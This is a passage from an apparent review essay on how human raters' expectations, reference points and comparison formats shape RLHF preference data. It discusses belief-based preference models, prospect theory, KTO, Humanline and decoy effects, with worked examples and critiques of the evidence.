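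Reusing old feedback can bring the problem back even in a version of COACH. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues extended the algorithm to neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) and trained agents in Minecraft within 10 to 15 minutes. They stored the trainer's comments and trained on them repeatedly to get more out of each one. They corrected for the newer policy being more or less likely to choose the old actions, but this does not update the comments, which the trainer made about a less capable agent.

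### Beliefs about what the agent can do

The agent's ability can also affect how good an action is. Overtaking on a narrow road may be sensible for a skilled driver and reckless for a beginner. The usual methods of learning from comparisons assume that people consider only what happens in the two clips. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that people also consider what the agent is likely to do in similar situations and after the clip ends. Their belief-based preference model keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but changes the scores. A clip's score is the sum of its actions' advantages, with less weight on later actions, multiplied by k, a measure of the rater's consistency. The advantages are calculated using the policy that the rater believes the agent will follow after training. An earlier version, the regret-based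 model, uses a perfect agent's policy instead.

Dandekar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a long road far from it. A rater who expects perfect driving prefers the clip of the short road. The car then learns to take that road, and may go over the edge if it steers less well than the rater expected. A rater who underestimates the car prefers the clip of the long road, so the car learns to take a route that wastes time.

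Suppose the long road is worth 0, and the short road is worth 1 if the car gets through and −1 if it falls. With a 90% chance of getting through, the short road is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With a 30% chance, it is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The clip looks identical in both cases, but the long road is the better choice when the chance is below 50%.

Dandekar and colleagues also calculate how much a mistaken belief can cost. If the rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, then:

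loss in expected reward ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

γ is the discount factor, which says how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The mistake can make the agent choose the wrong action in one situation, at a cost of at most δ each time. Even if the agent were in that situation at every step, the total would be δ(1 + γ + γ² + ...), which equals δ / (1 − γ). With δ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 20. It will usually be much smaller, because most situations do not come up at every step.

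The proof assumes perfectly consistent raters, single-step clips, and an agent that stores its choice for each situation separately and follows every preference. In a neural network, a mistake about one situation can change behaviour in others, so the bound no longer applies.

### Whether accurate beliefs help

Dandekar and colleagues use this theory to recommend that raters judge actions with an accurate idea of how capable the agent will be after training, rather than assume that it will be perfect. Assuming perfection is right only when the agent is capable of perfect behaviour and learns from unlimited, error-free comparisons.

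The test used a simulated grid with cliffs, where agents made a fixed share of their moves at random. Simulated raters compared the agents' paths, each with its own assumption about how large that share was. The table shows the average reward after training for raters who assumed no random moves and for raters who knew the actual share.

| Random moves by the agent | Rater assumes none | Rater assumes the true share |
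|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

The two clumsiest agents did better when the rater had accurate beliefs about their abilities, because otherwise they learned to walk too close to the cliffs. But the agent with 10% random moves did worse under accurate beliefs than when the rater assumed it was perfect, and this loss of 1.64 was larger than either of the gains. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the one that leads to the best trained agent, and then equate it with an accurate belief about the agent's abilities. This result suggests that the two can differ. The case for accuracy is strongest when the agent has serious limitations that the rater doesn't know about.

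### The driving study

Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether beliefs affect real people's preferences. They recruited 259 participants to compare clips of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched a video in which the car obeyed the law and overtook a slower car safely. A second group saw the car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. A control group saw neither video.

Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route for the same length of time, but in one the car drove faster and left less room for error. In one pair, the car overtook a slow driver in one clip and stayed behind in the other. The researchers told people in the instructions that their answers would help to improve the car, hoping this would make them think about how it would behave in future.

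After attention checks, 146 people remained, and the researchers randomly dropped a few more to leave 46 in each group. For each person, they averaged only the answers given with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31. This means that if one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crash would have the stronger preference for caution 31 percentage points more often than the weaker one. The control group did not differ significantly from either group.

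This is fairly good evidence that seeing the agent's behaviour can change a comparison as well as a score. A poor opinion of the car counts against the fast clip more than the slow one, whereas a higher or lower standard for everything would affect both clips equally.

The filtering removed nearly half of the participants from the analysis, which leaves some doubt about the size of the effect. The videos may also have changed which answers people felt sure of, in which case the confidence rule would have selected different kinds of answers from the two groups.

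Participants' choices may also not have come from beliefs about this particular car, because a crash video could make people more cautious about driving in general. Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car should learn, and GPT-4 rated the crash group's answers as showing more worry about safety. This shows that the video affected what people said about the car, but not that their opinion of it caused their choices. Showing some participants a crash by a different car would be a better test.

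### Judging the agent or only the output

The alternative is to tell raters to ignore the agent and judge only the behaviour they are shown. Their labels would then remain useful if the agent improved, and developers could reuse them for a different agent. Raters would also not have to predict the results of a training process they know little about. If they followed the instruction, a misleading demonstration would not sway them so easily.

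Whether this is safe depends on what happens after the rating. In Christiano, Leike and colleagues' (2017) version of RLHF, the agent practises while the developer trains the reward model. If the agent keeps falling off the cliff and the reward model gives falls a low score, the agent can learn that the short road is too dangerous. The raters only need to recognise that a fall is bad. Dandekar and colleagues' simulated agents did not practise, because the algorithm trained them directly on the preferences. An agent trained that way depends much more on raters to anticipate its mistakes.

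It is hard to give raters accurate beliefs about an agent. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about its known limitations, or regularly showing them what the current agent does. They warn that the recordings must be representative, since a developer could otherwise steer the labels by hiding failures. But ideally, in their view, raters' beliefs would match how the agent will behave after training, and even a representative recording of an early version may make raters too pessimistic. Raters might then reject every attempt to overtake, which would prevent the agent from learning to do it safely even if it could have.

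### From grid worlds to text

Once a chatbot's answer is complete, the model takes no further steps that could go wrong. The user reads the same words whether a weak or a strong model wrote them, so the model's ability gives a rater no reason to prefer one answer to another. For ratings of whole answers, judging only the output seems the better rule. A good explanation of a tax form deserves the same credit whether or not the model usually explains tax forms well.

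A system's ability matters more when raters judge only part of a task. For example, a coding agent's proposal to rewrite a whole module may be better than a small repair if the agent can finish the rewrite, but much worse if it will fail halfway. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue and what the model could have done instead. In their mathematics, a term that depends only on the situation reduces to a constant when the model gives one complete response, but not when it works step by step. Their training method improved results on mathematical problems and human preference data, so the assumption can be useful in training, but their claim about how people judge rests mainly on older psychological research.

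The dog experiment is harder to apply to text. Its participants followed one learner, knew its history and were trying to change its behaviour. Someone paid to rate chatbot answers often doesn't know which version of a model wrote them, and the prompts may be unrelated, so they have little chance to learn how that model usually behaves. People who use one assistant every day are more like the experiment's participants. Some of them may also press the thumbs-down button to teach the system something rather than to record how good the answer was.

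An experiment could test these possibilities on text. Participants would read several weak or several strong answers, then judge the same final answer. Half would rate how useful it is to a reader, and half would give feedback to train the assistant. If only the trainers' scores depended on the earlier answers, the shift would come from trying to teach the assistant rather than from a changed view of quality. The researchers could also tell some participants that the earlier answers came from a different assistant. If the shift stayed the same, it would be an ordinary contrast with recent items, not an effect of the system's own past.

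## Prospect theory as a model of raters and as a training objective

The equation y = a + q − wR gives equal weight to gains and losses relative to the reference point, but a wrong answer may annoy a rater who expected a correct one much more than an unusually good answer would please them. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1979 to explain how people choose between gambles, describes this asymmetry. AI researchers have since built its ideas into training methods, most directly in Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO).

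### Gains and losses

Kahneman and Tversky argued that people judge a gamble by its gains and losses from a reference point, which is often what they already have. Economists had usually assumed that people judge it by how much money they would end up with. A change also matters less the further it is from the reference point, which Kahneman and Tversky call diminishing sensitivity. For example, going from a $10 gain to a $20 gain feels like more than going from a $110 gain to a $120 gain. A loss also feels larger than a gain of the same size, which they call loss aversion.

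Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put these ideas into a formula. In the symbols of the rating equation, the felt value v of an outcome q is:

v = (q − R)^0.88 if q is at or above R

v = −2.25 × (R − q)^0.88 if q is below R

Because of the exponent, a gain twice as large feels only 1.84 times as good. The factor of 2.25 makes a loss feel 2.25 times as strong as an equal gain. If the exponent and the factor were both 1, v would be q − R, which is the rating equation with w = 1 and no constant.

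The values 0.88 and 2.25 come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three hours on a computer choosing between gambles and sure sums of money. In some questions, they said how much they would have to stand to win to accept a gamble with even odds of winning or losing. The median answer was $101 when the possible loss was $50, and $202 when it was $100. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formula to each student separately and took the medians.

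In prospect theory, people also give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. By Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for gains, a 5% chance of a prize influences people about as much as a 13% chance should, and a 95% chance about as much as a 79% chance should. Someone scoring a finished answer faces no gamble, so this weighting has no obvious bearing on ratings, although a later training method relies on it.

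Loss aversion is controversial. Collins discusses criticisms of it by Yechiam and by Gal and Rucker in *Kahneman and Tversky’s “debatable” loss aversion assumption*. He is not sure he agrees with them, particularly with Gal and Rucker's stronger statements.

### Expectations as the reference point

Prospect theory's predictions depend on the reference point, which researchers have usually assumed is the status quo. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, propose that the reference point is what a person recently expected. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 feels a loss, even if the job makes them richer than before. Someone who misses a concert they expected to attend feels worse than someone who never planned to go.

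Kőszegi and Rabin argue that most experiments can't distinguish the two ideas, because the participants probably expected to keep what they had. They call their assumption extreme and adopt it mainly because it makes sense of existing results and fits common intuitions.

For raters, the proposal would connect several reference points that otherwise seem unrelated, because the last few outputs, an advertisement and a system's past behaviour can all change what a rater expects next. Kőszegi and Rabin also think that the reference point doesn't adjust immediately to news. Someone who has long expected $100 and learns five minutes beforehand that they won't get it still feels the loss. Similarly, telling raters that the next answers come from a weaker model might not lower their standard straight away.

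A goal can also serve as a reference point. In *Reference dependence*, Collins describes two people who each do 35 sit-ups. The one who aimed for 31 is pleased, and the one who aimed for 39 is disappointed. Rating guidelines can set a goal too. If they ask for cited sources, a rater may mark down an answer without any, even after learning to expect none in most answers.

In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, overall utility is the ordinary value of an outcome plus the value of the gain or loss relative to a reference point. If the value of the gain or loss is linear with a slope of 1, an output with ordinary value q and reference point R has a total value of q + (q − R), or 2q − R. Halving this to return to the original scale gives q − 0.5R, so w is 0.5. A rater can therefore have a partly fixed standard and still react to expectations.

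Their model also implies that people are happier with a given outcome if they expected less. Morabito and colleagues' chatbot experiment is evidence against this as a general rule for AI ratings, perhaps because expectations affected how participants perceived the chatbot as well as giving them a point of comparison.

### Two outputs and three reference points

The table shows the felt value of two outputs, one of quality 5 and one of quality 6, to a rater whose reference point is 4, 5.5 or 7. The last column applies the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model to the difference in felt value.

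| Reference point | Felt value of quality 5 | Felt value of quality 6 | Gap | Chance that the better output wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.84 | 0.84 | 70% |
| 5.5 | −1.22 | 0.54 | 1.77 | 85% |
| 7 | −4.14 | −2.25 | 1.89 | 87% |

The better output wins more often when the rater expects more, even though the outputs are the same. With a reference point of 4, both outputs are gains, but with a reference point of 7, both are losses, so the difference between them counts 2.25 times as much. A reference point could therefore affect pairwise comparisons, unlike in the linear equation, where R cancels out and the gap is always 1.

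Nearly all of this comes from loss aversion. If the factor were 1 instead of 2.25, the gaps would be 0.84, 1.09 and 0.84, and the better output would win 70%, 75% and 70% of the time. So if the critics of loss aversion are right, the example is much less convincing.

The calculation is only an illustration. Tversky and Kahneman's constants describe choices about money, and there is no good reason to expect the same values when people judge the quality of a poem or a tax explanation. The percentages also depend on how much each unit of felt value counts in the logistic function. Doubling that weight would change them to 84%, 97% and 98%.

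In *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, Lepel and Barakat (2024) train agents to maximise the prospect-theory value of their total reward. They also borrow the constants 0.88 and 2.25 for their running example. They assume that developers already know how people value gains and losses, and leave learning this from human feedback to future work.

*Reference dependence loss aversion and brand choice* combined reference points with a logistic choice model outside gambling, using scanner data from shops. It used a version of the value function that Tversky and Kahneman had extended in 1991 to products with several attributes. The combined model fitted and predicted purchases better than a standard choice model, and shoppers showed significant loss aversion. But a rater usually loses nothing by picking the worse answer, whereas shoppers spend their own money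 and have to live with what they buy.

The example also assumes raters care only about gains and losses. If half of an output's value is its quality and the other half is the felt gain or loss, as in the halved version of Kőszegi and Rabin's model, the better output wins 72%, 80% and 81% of the time. The spread across reference points shrinks from 17 percentage points to about 9.

Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people compare an outcome with every outcome they thought possible, weighted by how likely each seemed. If only gains and losses count, a rater who thinks that qualities 4 and 7 are equally likely has an average gap of 1.37 and picks the better output 80% of the time. A rater who is sure of 5.5 has the same average expectation but picks the better output 85% of the time. If this is right, a developer who wants to predict a rater's choices needs to know the spread of recent quality as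 well as its average.

### How KTO works

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) turned prospect theory into a method for training language models. The standard alternative was direct preference optimisation (DPO, 2023), which trains the policy on pairwise comparisons without a separate reward model. KTO needs only a "desirable" or "undesirable" label on each output, such as a thumbs up or down. A developer with pairwise comparisons can still use KTO by assuming that each winner is desirable and each loser undesirable, although Ethayarajh and colleagues call this assumption naive.

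The algorithm keeps two copies of the model. One stays as it was at the start, and the other learns. For each labelled answer, the algorithm calculates an implied reward:

r = log(probability of the answer in the trained model / probability in the starting model)

r is about 1.1 if training has made an answer three times as likely, and about −1.1 if it has made the answer a third as likely. The rater supplies only the label, which is not used to calculate r.

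KTO then compares r with a reference point, z0, which is the average implied reward of the trained model's own answers. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two copies, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose the model has only two possible answers to a prompt, A and B, and gave each half the time at the start.

| Share of A after training | r for A | r for B | z0 | A relative to z0 | B relative to z0 |
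|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.19 | 0.28 | −1.11 |
| 95% | 0.64 | −2.30 | 0.49 | 0.15 | −2.80 |

A's lead over z0 shrinks from 0.28 to 0.15 as A becomes the model's usual answer. The advantage function in the previous section behaves the same way, because V is also an average over what the policy usually does.

The value of an example depends on its label:

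v = λD × σ(β(r − z0)) if the answer is desirable

v = λU × σ(β(z0 − r)) if the answer is undesirable

loss = average of (λ − v) over all examples

Here σ is the logistic function, and λ in the loss is λD for desirable examples and λU for undesirable ones. β controls how quickly the value levels off, and 0.1 works well in most cases. If β is 0.1, both weights are 1, r is 12 and z0 is 2, a desirable answer has a value of σ(1) = 0.73 and a loss of 0.27, while an undesirable one has a value of 0.27 and a loss of 0.73. Ethayarajh and colleagues use the logistic function because the exponent in Tversky and Kahneman's formula makes training numerically unstable. The logistic function still gives diminishing sensitivity on both sides of the reference point, but it does not produce loss aversion by itself.

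The two weights are meant to represent loss aversion, but both default to 1, so standard KTO treats gains and losses alike. When one label is more common than the other, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend adjusting the weights so that desirable examples count between 1 and 1.5 times as much as undesirable ones in total. Loss aversion would instead give undesirable examples more weight, which they suggest doing for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

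The exact z0 would take too long to calculate, because the model would have to generate many new answers. The algorithm instead estimates it from a small batch of training examples. It pairs each prompt with the next example's answer, and the last prompt with the first answer. It then averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and uses zero if the average is negative. For example, log-ratios of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3 give an estimate of 0.2. The algorithm avoids the original pairs because people often chose those answers for being especially good or bad, which would distort the average.

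During each update, the algorithm holds z0 fixed. The label alone determines whether training makes an answer more or less likely, and z0 affects only how much. The effect is greatest when r equals z0. With β at 0.1, an answer whose r is 50 above or below z0 has about a 38th of that effect. Under KTO, answers that the model has already learned well, or that strongly contradict it, therefore have little effect.

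### The algorithm's reference point and the rater's

KTO calculates z0 from the policy and the starting model, not from what any rater had seen or expected. A rater who has just seen weak outputs can give an output a thumbs up, while a rater who has just seen strong ones gives the same output a thumbs down. If both labels are in the same batch, they have the same z0. KTO pushes the output's probability up for one label and down for the other, as if the raters simply disagreed.

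The two reference points can also change independently. At the start of training, z0 is zero however demanding the raters are. If a developer begins another round with the latest model as the new starting copy, z0 returns to zero, but raters who have got used to better answers may keep their higher standard.

Ethayarajh and colleagues describe z0 in human terms, assuming that people judge an answer against all the answers the model could give. They also defend the rough batch estimate by arguing that a person's own reference point would be biased, because people give too much weight to outputs they recently judged. This is a plausible description of a rater, but a training batch can mix labels from many people, and the algorithm has no record of which outputs each person had just seen.

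A later method has the same gap between description and calculation. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, adapt KTO's loss to control tasks such as robotics, where people label short recordings of behaviour as safe or unsafe. They define the reference point as the expected score of the recordings that people have "encountered" under the policy. In practice, they average scores over the whole stored dataset, using the probabilities of the policy being trained, rather than over the recordings that one person had watched before giving a label.

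### KTO's results and what they say about raters

In the 2024 experiments, KTO generally matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. It also worked with very unbalanced data. When Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable examples for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO still beat DPO trained on all of the data.

Human judges also compared answers from KTO-trained and DPO-trained versions of the language model Mistral 7B with answers already in the dataset, making 214 comparisons for each version. The KTO version won 72.9% of the time and the DPO version 62.1%, a significant difference. When GPT-4 was the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%.

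Other experiments changed parts of the method. The table shows scores on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO with z0 set to zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with undesirable examples counting double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO without diminishing sensitivity to losses | 42.5 | 43.2 |
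| KTO with a straight line instead of the logistic function | 42.0 | 6.1 |

Removing the reference point, z0, lowered KTO's scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BIG-Bench Hard. With z0, KTO led DPO by 13.5 and 8.5 points on these benchmarks. It kept most of that lead without z0, and the shape of the value function mattered more than the reference point.

The version with double weight on undesirable examples is the closest to human loss aversion, and it did much worse than standard KTO on both tests. If KTO worked because it copied human psychology, a factor near 2.25 should have helped. But the weights depend on the label, while loss aversion in prospect theory depends on whether an outcome is above or below the reference point. The two match only once training has pushed every desirable answer above z0 and every undesirable one below it.

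A more basic problem is that the preferences in this experiment came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which AI models supply the feedback, so no human rater's loss aversion or expectations could have directly shaped them. Some of the other experiments used human judgments, but no experiment varied or recorded what raters had seen before.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also suggest that KTO copes better with contradictory labels, an explanation that does not depend on raters' reference points. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B and 40% prefer B. With β at 0.1, DPO's ideal policy multiplies the starting odds of A against B by (0.6 / 0.4)^10, which is about 58. If the starting model was 100 times as likely to give B as A, the trained model will still favour B, the minority's choice. A KTO update with equal weights always moves the odds towards A. KTO also gives little weight to labels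 that strongly contradict the model, some of which may be mistakes.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that several successful training methods, including DPO, work partly because they reflect human biases. As evidence, they compare two methods that fit their definition of a "human-aware loss" with two that don't. The human-aware methods did at least as well at every model size, and significantly better from 13 billion parameters upwards. But the four methods differ in many other ways, and they acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether being human-aware is what helps. They also write that the value function for money is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text.

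KTO's success is therefore good evidence that developers can train models on yes-or-no labels, but only weak evidence that raters use reference points. It also gives no estimate of w or of a rater's loss aversion. A direct test would record what each rater saw before every judgment and check whether a value function with a reference point based on what the rater had seen predicts the labels better than one that uses z0.

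Developers and researchers have since moved on from KTO to some extent. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, published that September, named DPO and KTO as the most popular methods for training on stored outputs, but noted that methods that keep generating and scoring new outputs can reach higher performance. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, explain KTO's loss when introducing their own method, but test that method only against DPO and SimPO, a simplified relative of DPO. Together with Gong and colleagues' adaptation, this suggests that KTO was still a familiar starting point in 2026, though new methods were no longer always tested against it.

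### Humanline and perceived probability

Liu and colleagues use the other part of prospect theory, which describes how people perceive probabilities, to explain why methods that train on fresh outputs do better. They argue that how useful people find a model depends on what they think it is likely to produce, and that people overestimate the chance of extreme outputs. Training examples should therefore follow these perceived probabilities. Fresh outputs from the current policy match them more closely than stored outputs from another model do, though not exactly.

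They illustrate the distortion with a gamble that has a 60% chance of winning $50 and a 20% chance of winning $100. A person might treat the chance of winning at least $50 as 80%, which is correct, but the chance of winning $100 as 30%. The $100 prize then has a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.2, and the $50 prize has a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.6.

The paper also reinterprets clipping, a feature of two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. Clipping limits how much the algorithm can gain from a large change in the probability of a token (a word or word fragment). Its inventors introduced it to keep training stable. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain limiting conditions, clipping is a special case of a sampling procedure that imitates distorted probabilities.

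Liu and colleagues' own method makes two changes to DPO, KTO or GRPO. Every few steps, it replaces the reference copy of the model with the policy from just before the latest update. It also limits the ratio between each token's probabilities under the current policy and the reference copy, usually to between 0.22 and 4.48, before calculating the loss. Liu and colleagues replace the reference regularly because, they say, the standard for judging a policy changes as the policy improves. The new standard is still a copy of the model, and nobody asked raters what they expected, although the reasoning resembles a description of a rater whose expectations rise.

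On an instruction-following task, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a win rate 1.3 to 1.6 times as high when trained on fresh outputs as when trained on stored ones. With the two changes, training on stored outputs did as well as training on fresh ones, and for GRPO this training was more than six times as fast. In a mathematics experiment with a smaller model, the modified GRPO generated new outputs 1/64 as often as the ordinary version and reached the same accuracy of 59.3%.

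These gains depend on good data. Training on the quarter of stored outputs with the lowest probability under the starting model gave significantly worse results than training on the rest. Most of the improvement came from regularly replacing the reference copy, but replacing it at every step made training collapse in the mathematics experiment.

The results are no stronger than KTO's as evidence about human perception. A reward model scored the outputs in the instruction task, GPT-4.1 judged the finished models, and a program could check the mathematics answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception may still matter in mathematics because models reason in human language. A simpler explanation is that the two changes make training on old data work better, regardless of who or what judges the answers.

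The theory also assumes that people distort the probabilities of AI outputs as they do the probabilities of winning money. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that measuring the distortion over so many possible outputs would be intractable. Ethayarajh, who worked on both papers, and his colleagues left perceived probability out of KTO in 2024 because people do not see the full range of what a model might say. That objection still applies to someone who sees one or two answers to each prompt. Researchers could test a simpler version of the claim by showing people a sample of a model's answers and asking how often it would produce one as good as the best or as bad as the worst. If people consistently guessed too high, the central assumption of *Humanline* would have some direct support.

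## What side-by-side comparison removes and what it leaves

The standard proposal for avoiding contrast effects is to ask raters which of two outputs is better. This removes the simplest kind of shift in judgment, because a rater who has grown demanding after a run of strong outputs should be equally demanding of both, but other kinds remain. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, reports other objections to single scores, which Belz and Kow made in 2010: rating scales are unintuitive, raters agree poorly, and most statistical measures don't suit scores whose steps may be unequal.

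### A shared reference point

Suppose a rater judges outputs of quality q1 and q2 against the same reference point. By the equation y = a + q − wR, the difference between the two ratings is:

(a + q1 − wR) − (a + q2 − wR) = q1 − q2

The reference point drops out of the comparison, whatever the value of w. The constant a drops out too, so it doesn't matter whether the rater is strict or has become more generous with practice. Suppose two outputs have quality 7 and 6, with w at 0.5 and a at 2.5. A rater whose reference point is 3 would score them 8 and 7, and a rater whose reference point is 7 would score them 6 and 5. Either way, the better output scores 1 point higher.

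But a rater usually reads one answer before the other, and the first may move the reference point for the second. If R moves a share λ of the way towards each new item, as in the updating rule described earlier, the first output gains an advantage of wλ(q1 − R). With w and λ both at 0.5 and R at 4, the first of two outputs of quality 8 leads by 1 point. If the developer randomises the order, R cancels on average. The rater can also reread the first answer, which should weaken the effect.

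### Shifts that do not cancel

The algebra holds only when a shift adds the same amount to both scores. Prospect theory's value function is curved, so moving the reference point can change the two scores by different amounts. This is why the better output's chance of winning depended on the reference point in the previous section's example.

A change in the spread of the scale does not cancel out in a side-by-side comparison either. In the range-frequency example, the speech systems of quality 5 and 6 were about 0.8 points apart when all five systems were included and 2 points apart when the two worst were left out. A rater comparing them directly would still prefer the better one. But if the rater perceives a wider gap, the Bradley–Terry model implies the better system's chance of winning rises from about 70% to 88%, and a reward model would learn a larger difference between the same two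 systems. If the rater only uses the numbers differently, the choice should not change.

Labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" can bring back reference-point effects because they are absolute ratings of the gap between two outputs. A moderate gap may seem slight after several pairs in which one answer was nonsense, and large after several pairs of near-identical answers. If a developer gives "much better" pairs more weight in training, this effect carries over into the weights. Reducing the labels to wins and losses prevents this but discards information about the size of the gap.

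The hardest shift to correct is a change in which qualities the rater notices. Suppose one answer scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for style, and another scores 6 and 7. A rater who gives accuracy 70% of the weight prefers the first answer, by 6.8 to 6.3, but one who weights the two qualities equally prefers the second, by 6.5 to 6. Dandekar and colleagues' driving study may be an example, since people who had watched the car crash leaned further towards the cautious clip in each pair.

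### Joint and separate evaluation

Putting two options side by side can change which qualities count. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students to imagine hiring a programmer who would use a computer language called KY. Some saw two candidates together and others saw only one, and all stated the salary they would pay. The table gives the average offers, which Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) report in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*.

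| Programs written in KY | Grade average (out of 5) | Offer when seen together | Offer when seen alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| 10 | 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

When the students saw both candidates, they offered more to the experienced one. When they saw only one candidate, they offered more to the one with better grades. The $2,000 lead in the joint condition could by itself be due to chance, but the reversal between conditions was highly significant.

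Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. The students knew what a grade of 4.9 meant at their own university, but few had any idea whether 10 programs was a lot. On a scale from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea), their average answer was 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for experience. Seeing 70 programs beside 10 helped them judge experience. In another experiment (Hsee, 1998), people saw either or both of two sets of dishes. One had 24 intact dishes, and the other had the same 24, seven more intact dishes and a few broken ones. People judged the smaller set more favourably when they saw the sets separately, but preferred the larger one when they saw both.

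In this account, reference points matter mainly when people see only one option. Hsee and colleagues give the example of two business school applicants who scored 610 and 590 on an admission test. If each applicant is judged alone, evaluators who know nothing about the test will rate them about the same. Evaluators who know that the average is 600 will consider 610 good and 590 bad, but if they think the average is 500, they will consider both good. Knowing the best and worst possible scores also helps them judge a score, and a narrower range should make the 20-point difference matter more, as in range-frequency theory. Someone who sees both applicants can tell which score is higher without knowing any of this.

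Raters can easily judge tone, spelling and refusals from a single AI answer, but completeness is often hard to judge that way. An answer that lists four tax deductions may look thorough until the rater sees another that lists seven. Comparing answers side by side should therefore help raters notice omissions. It may also draw their attention to differences that would not matter to a user, such as one answer being slightly warmer than the other.

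Separate evaluation seems the better guide to how satisfied users will be, because a user normally sees only one answer. Joint evaluation is better at exposing faults that users would care about if they knew of them. These faults matter even when they go unnoticed, since a user who never learns about the three missing deductions still loses money.

The usual rating session is somewhere between side-by-side comparison and fully separate evaluation. Hsee and colleagues point out that a person who evaluates several options in turn may remember the earlier ones and compare. In their cleanest separate condition, each person evaluates only one option, and almost no AI developer collects ratings that way.

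### Decoys and earlier pairs

Adding a third option can also change how people compare the first two. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave 153 business students choices among cars, beers, restaurants and three other kinds of product, each described by two attributes. Some sets included a decoy, which was worse than one option but not clearly worse than the other. One car's share rose from 44% without a decoy to 66% with one. Under most models of choice, including Bradley–Terry scores extended to three options, adding an option can never increase an existing option's share.

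The effect was much smaller when the same people chose twice. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys, and the target's share was 53%, down from 56%. Huber and colleagues suggest that many students repeated their earlier choices.

They also offer several explanations for the decoy effect, one being that a decoy of very low quality widens the range of quality, which may make the competitor's advantage in quality seem smaller. But *Choice in Context* (Simonson and Tversky, 1992) cites later work in which widening the range had no significant effect. It proposes that people respond to the trade-offs they see, so an option that is clearly a better deal than the decoy looks like a good deal in general. In one of its experiments, adding a less attractive model raised a microwave oven's share from 43% to 60%. Everyone had looked at all the ovens beforehand, so the decoy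 gave them no new information about the market.

A decoy can't directly affect a comparison between two answers, because there is no third option. It could affect the data when an interface shows three or more answers and the developer turns the ranking into pairs. For example, an interface might show a terse but correct answer, a friendly answer with a small mistake, and a friendly answer with a serious mistake. The seriously mistaken one might make the one with a small mistake look better than it would beside the terse answer alone.

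Earlier pairs may be a bigger concern for AI developers, since raters see many pairs in a row. Simonson and Tversky had people choose between computers that differed in memory and price. In the earlier pairs, extra memory cost $4 per kilobyte for some people and $0.50 for others. Everyone then saw the same later pairs, in which it cost $2. In these, 52% of those who had seen expensive memory chose the computer with more memory, compared with 18% of those who had seen cheap memory. In another experiment, a single earlier pair had an effect of similar size.

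The computer buyers could have been learning what memory normally costs. That explanation is less convincing for a version with gifts of cash and coupons, because the earlier exchange rate told people nothing about how much they would enjoy a book. Still, 73% of those who had seen cheap coupons later chose the gift with more cash, compared with 47% of those who had seen expensive ones. So a reference point can affect a side-by-side choice by changing what seems a fair exchange. A rater who has just seen answers that used 300 extra words to add one useful detail may be more willing to accept 100 extra words for another.

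No published study seems to have tested the decoy effect in people's comparisons of AI text. In the closest experiments, language models make the choices. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, found that a decoy made the model Flan-T5 choose a cheaper target product 20 percentage points more often, but an expensive one 18 points less often. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found the effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when they chose among job candidates. Its strength depended on the decoy, however, and GPT-4 did not show it in the initial test for a mechanical engineer position.

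People comparing prose may be less susceptible to the attraction effect. Frederick and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found that the effect usually disappears when people taste a drink or see the quality of a hotel room in a photo. They think it may be limited to products whose attributes are all given as numbers. Raters read an answer directly instead of seeing numerical scores for its accuracy and warmth.

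### When scores and choices disagree

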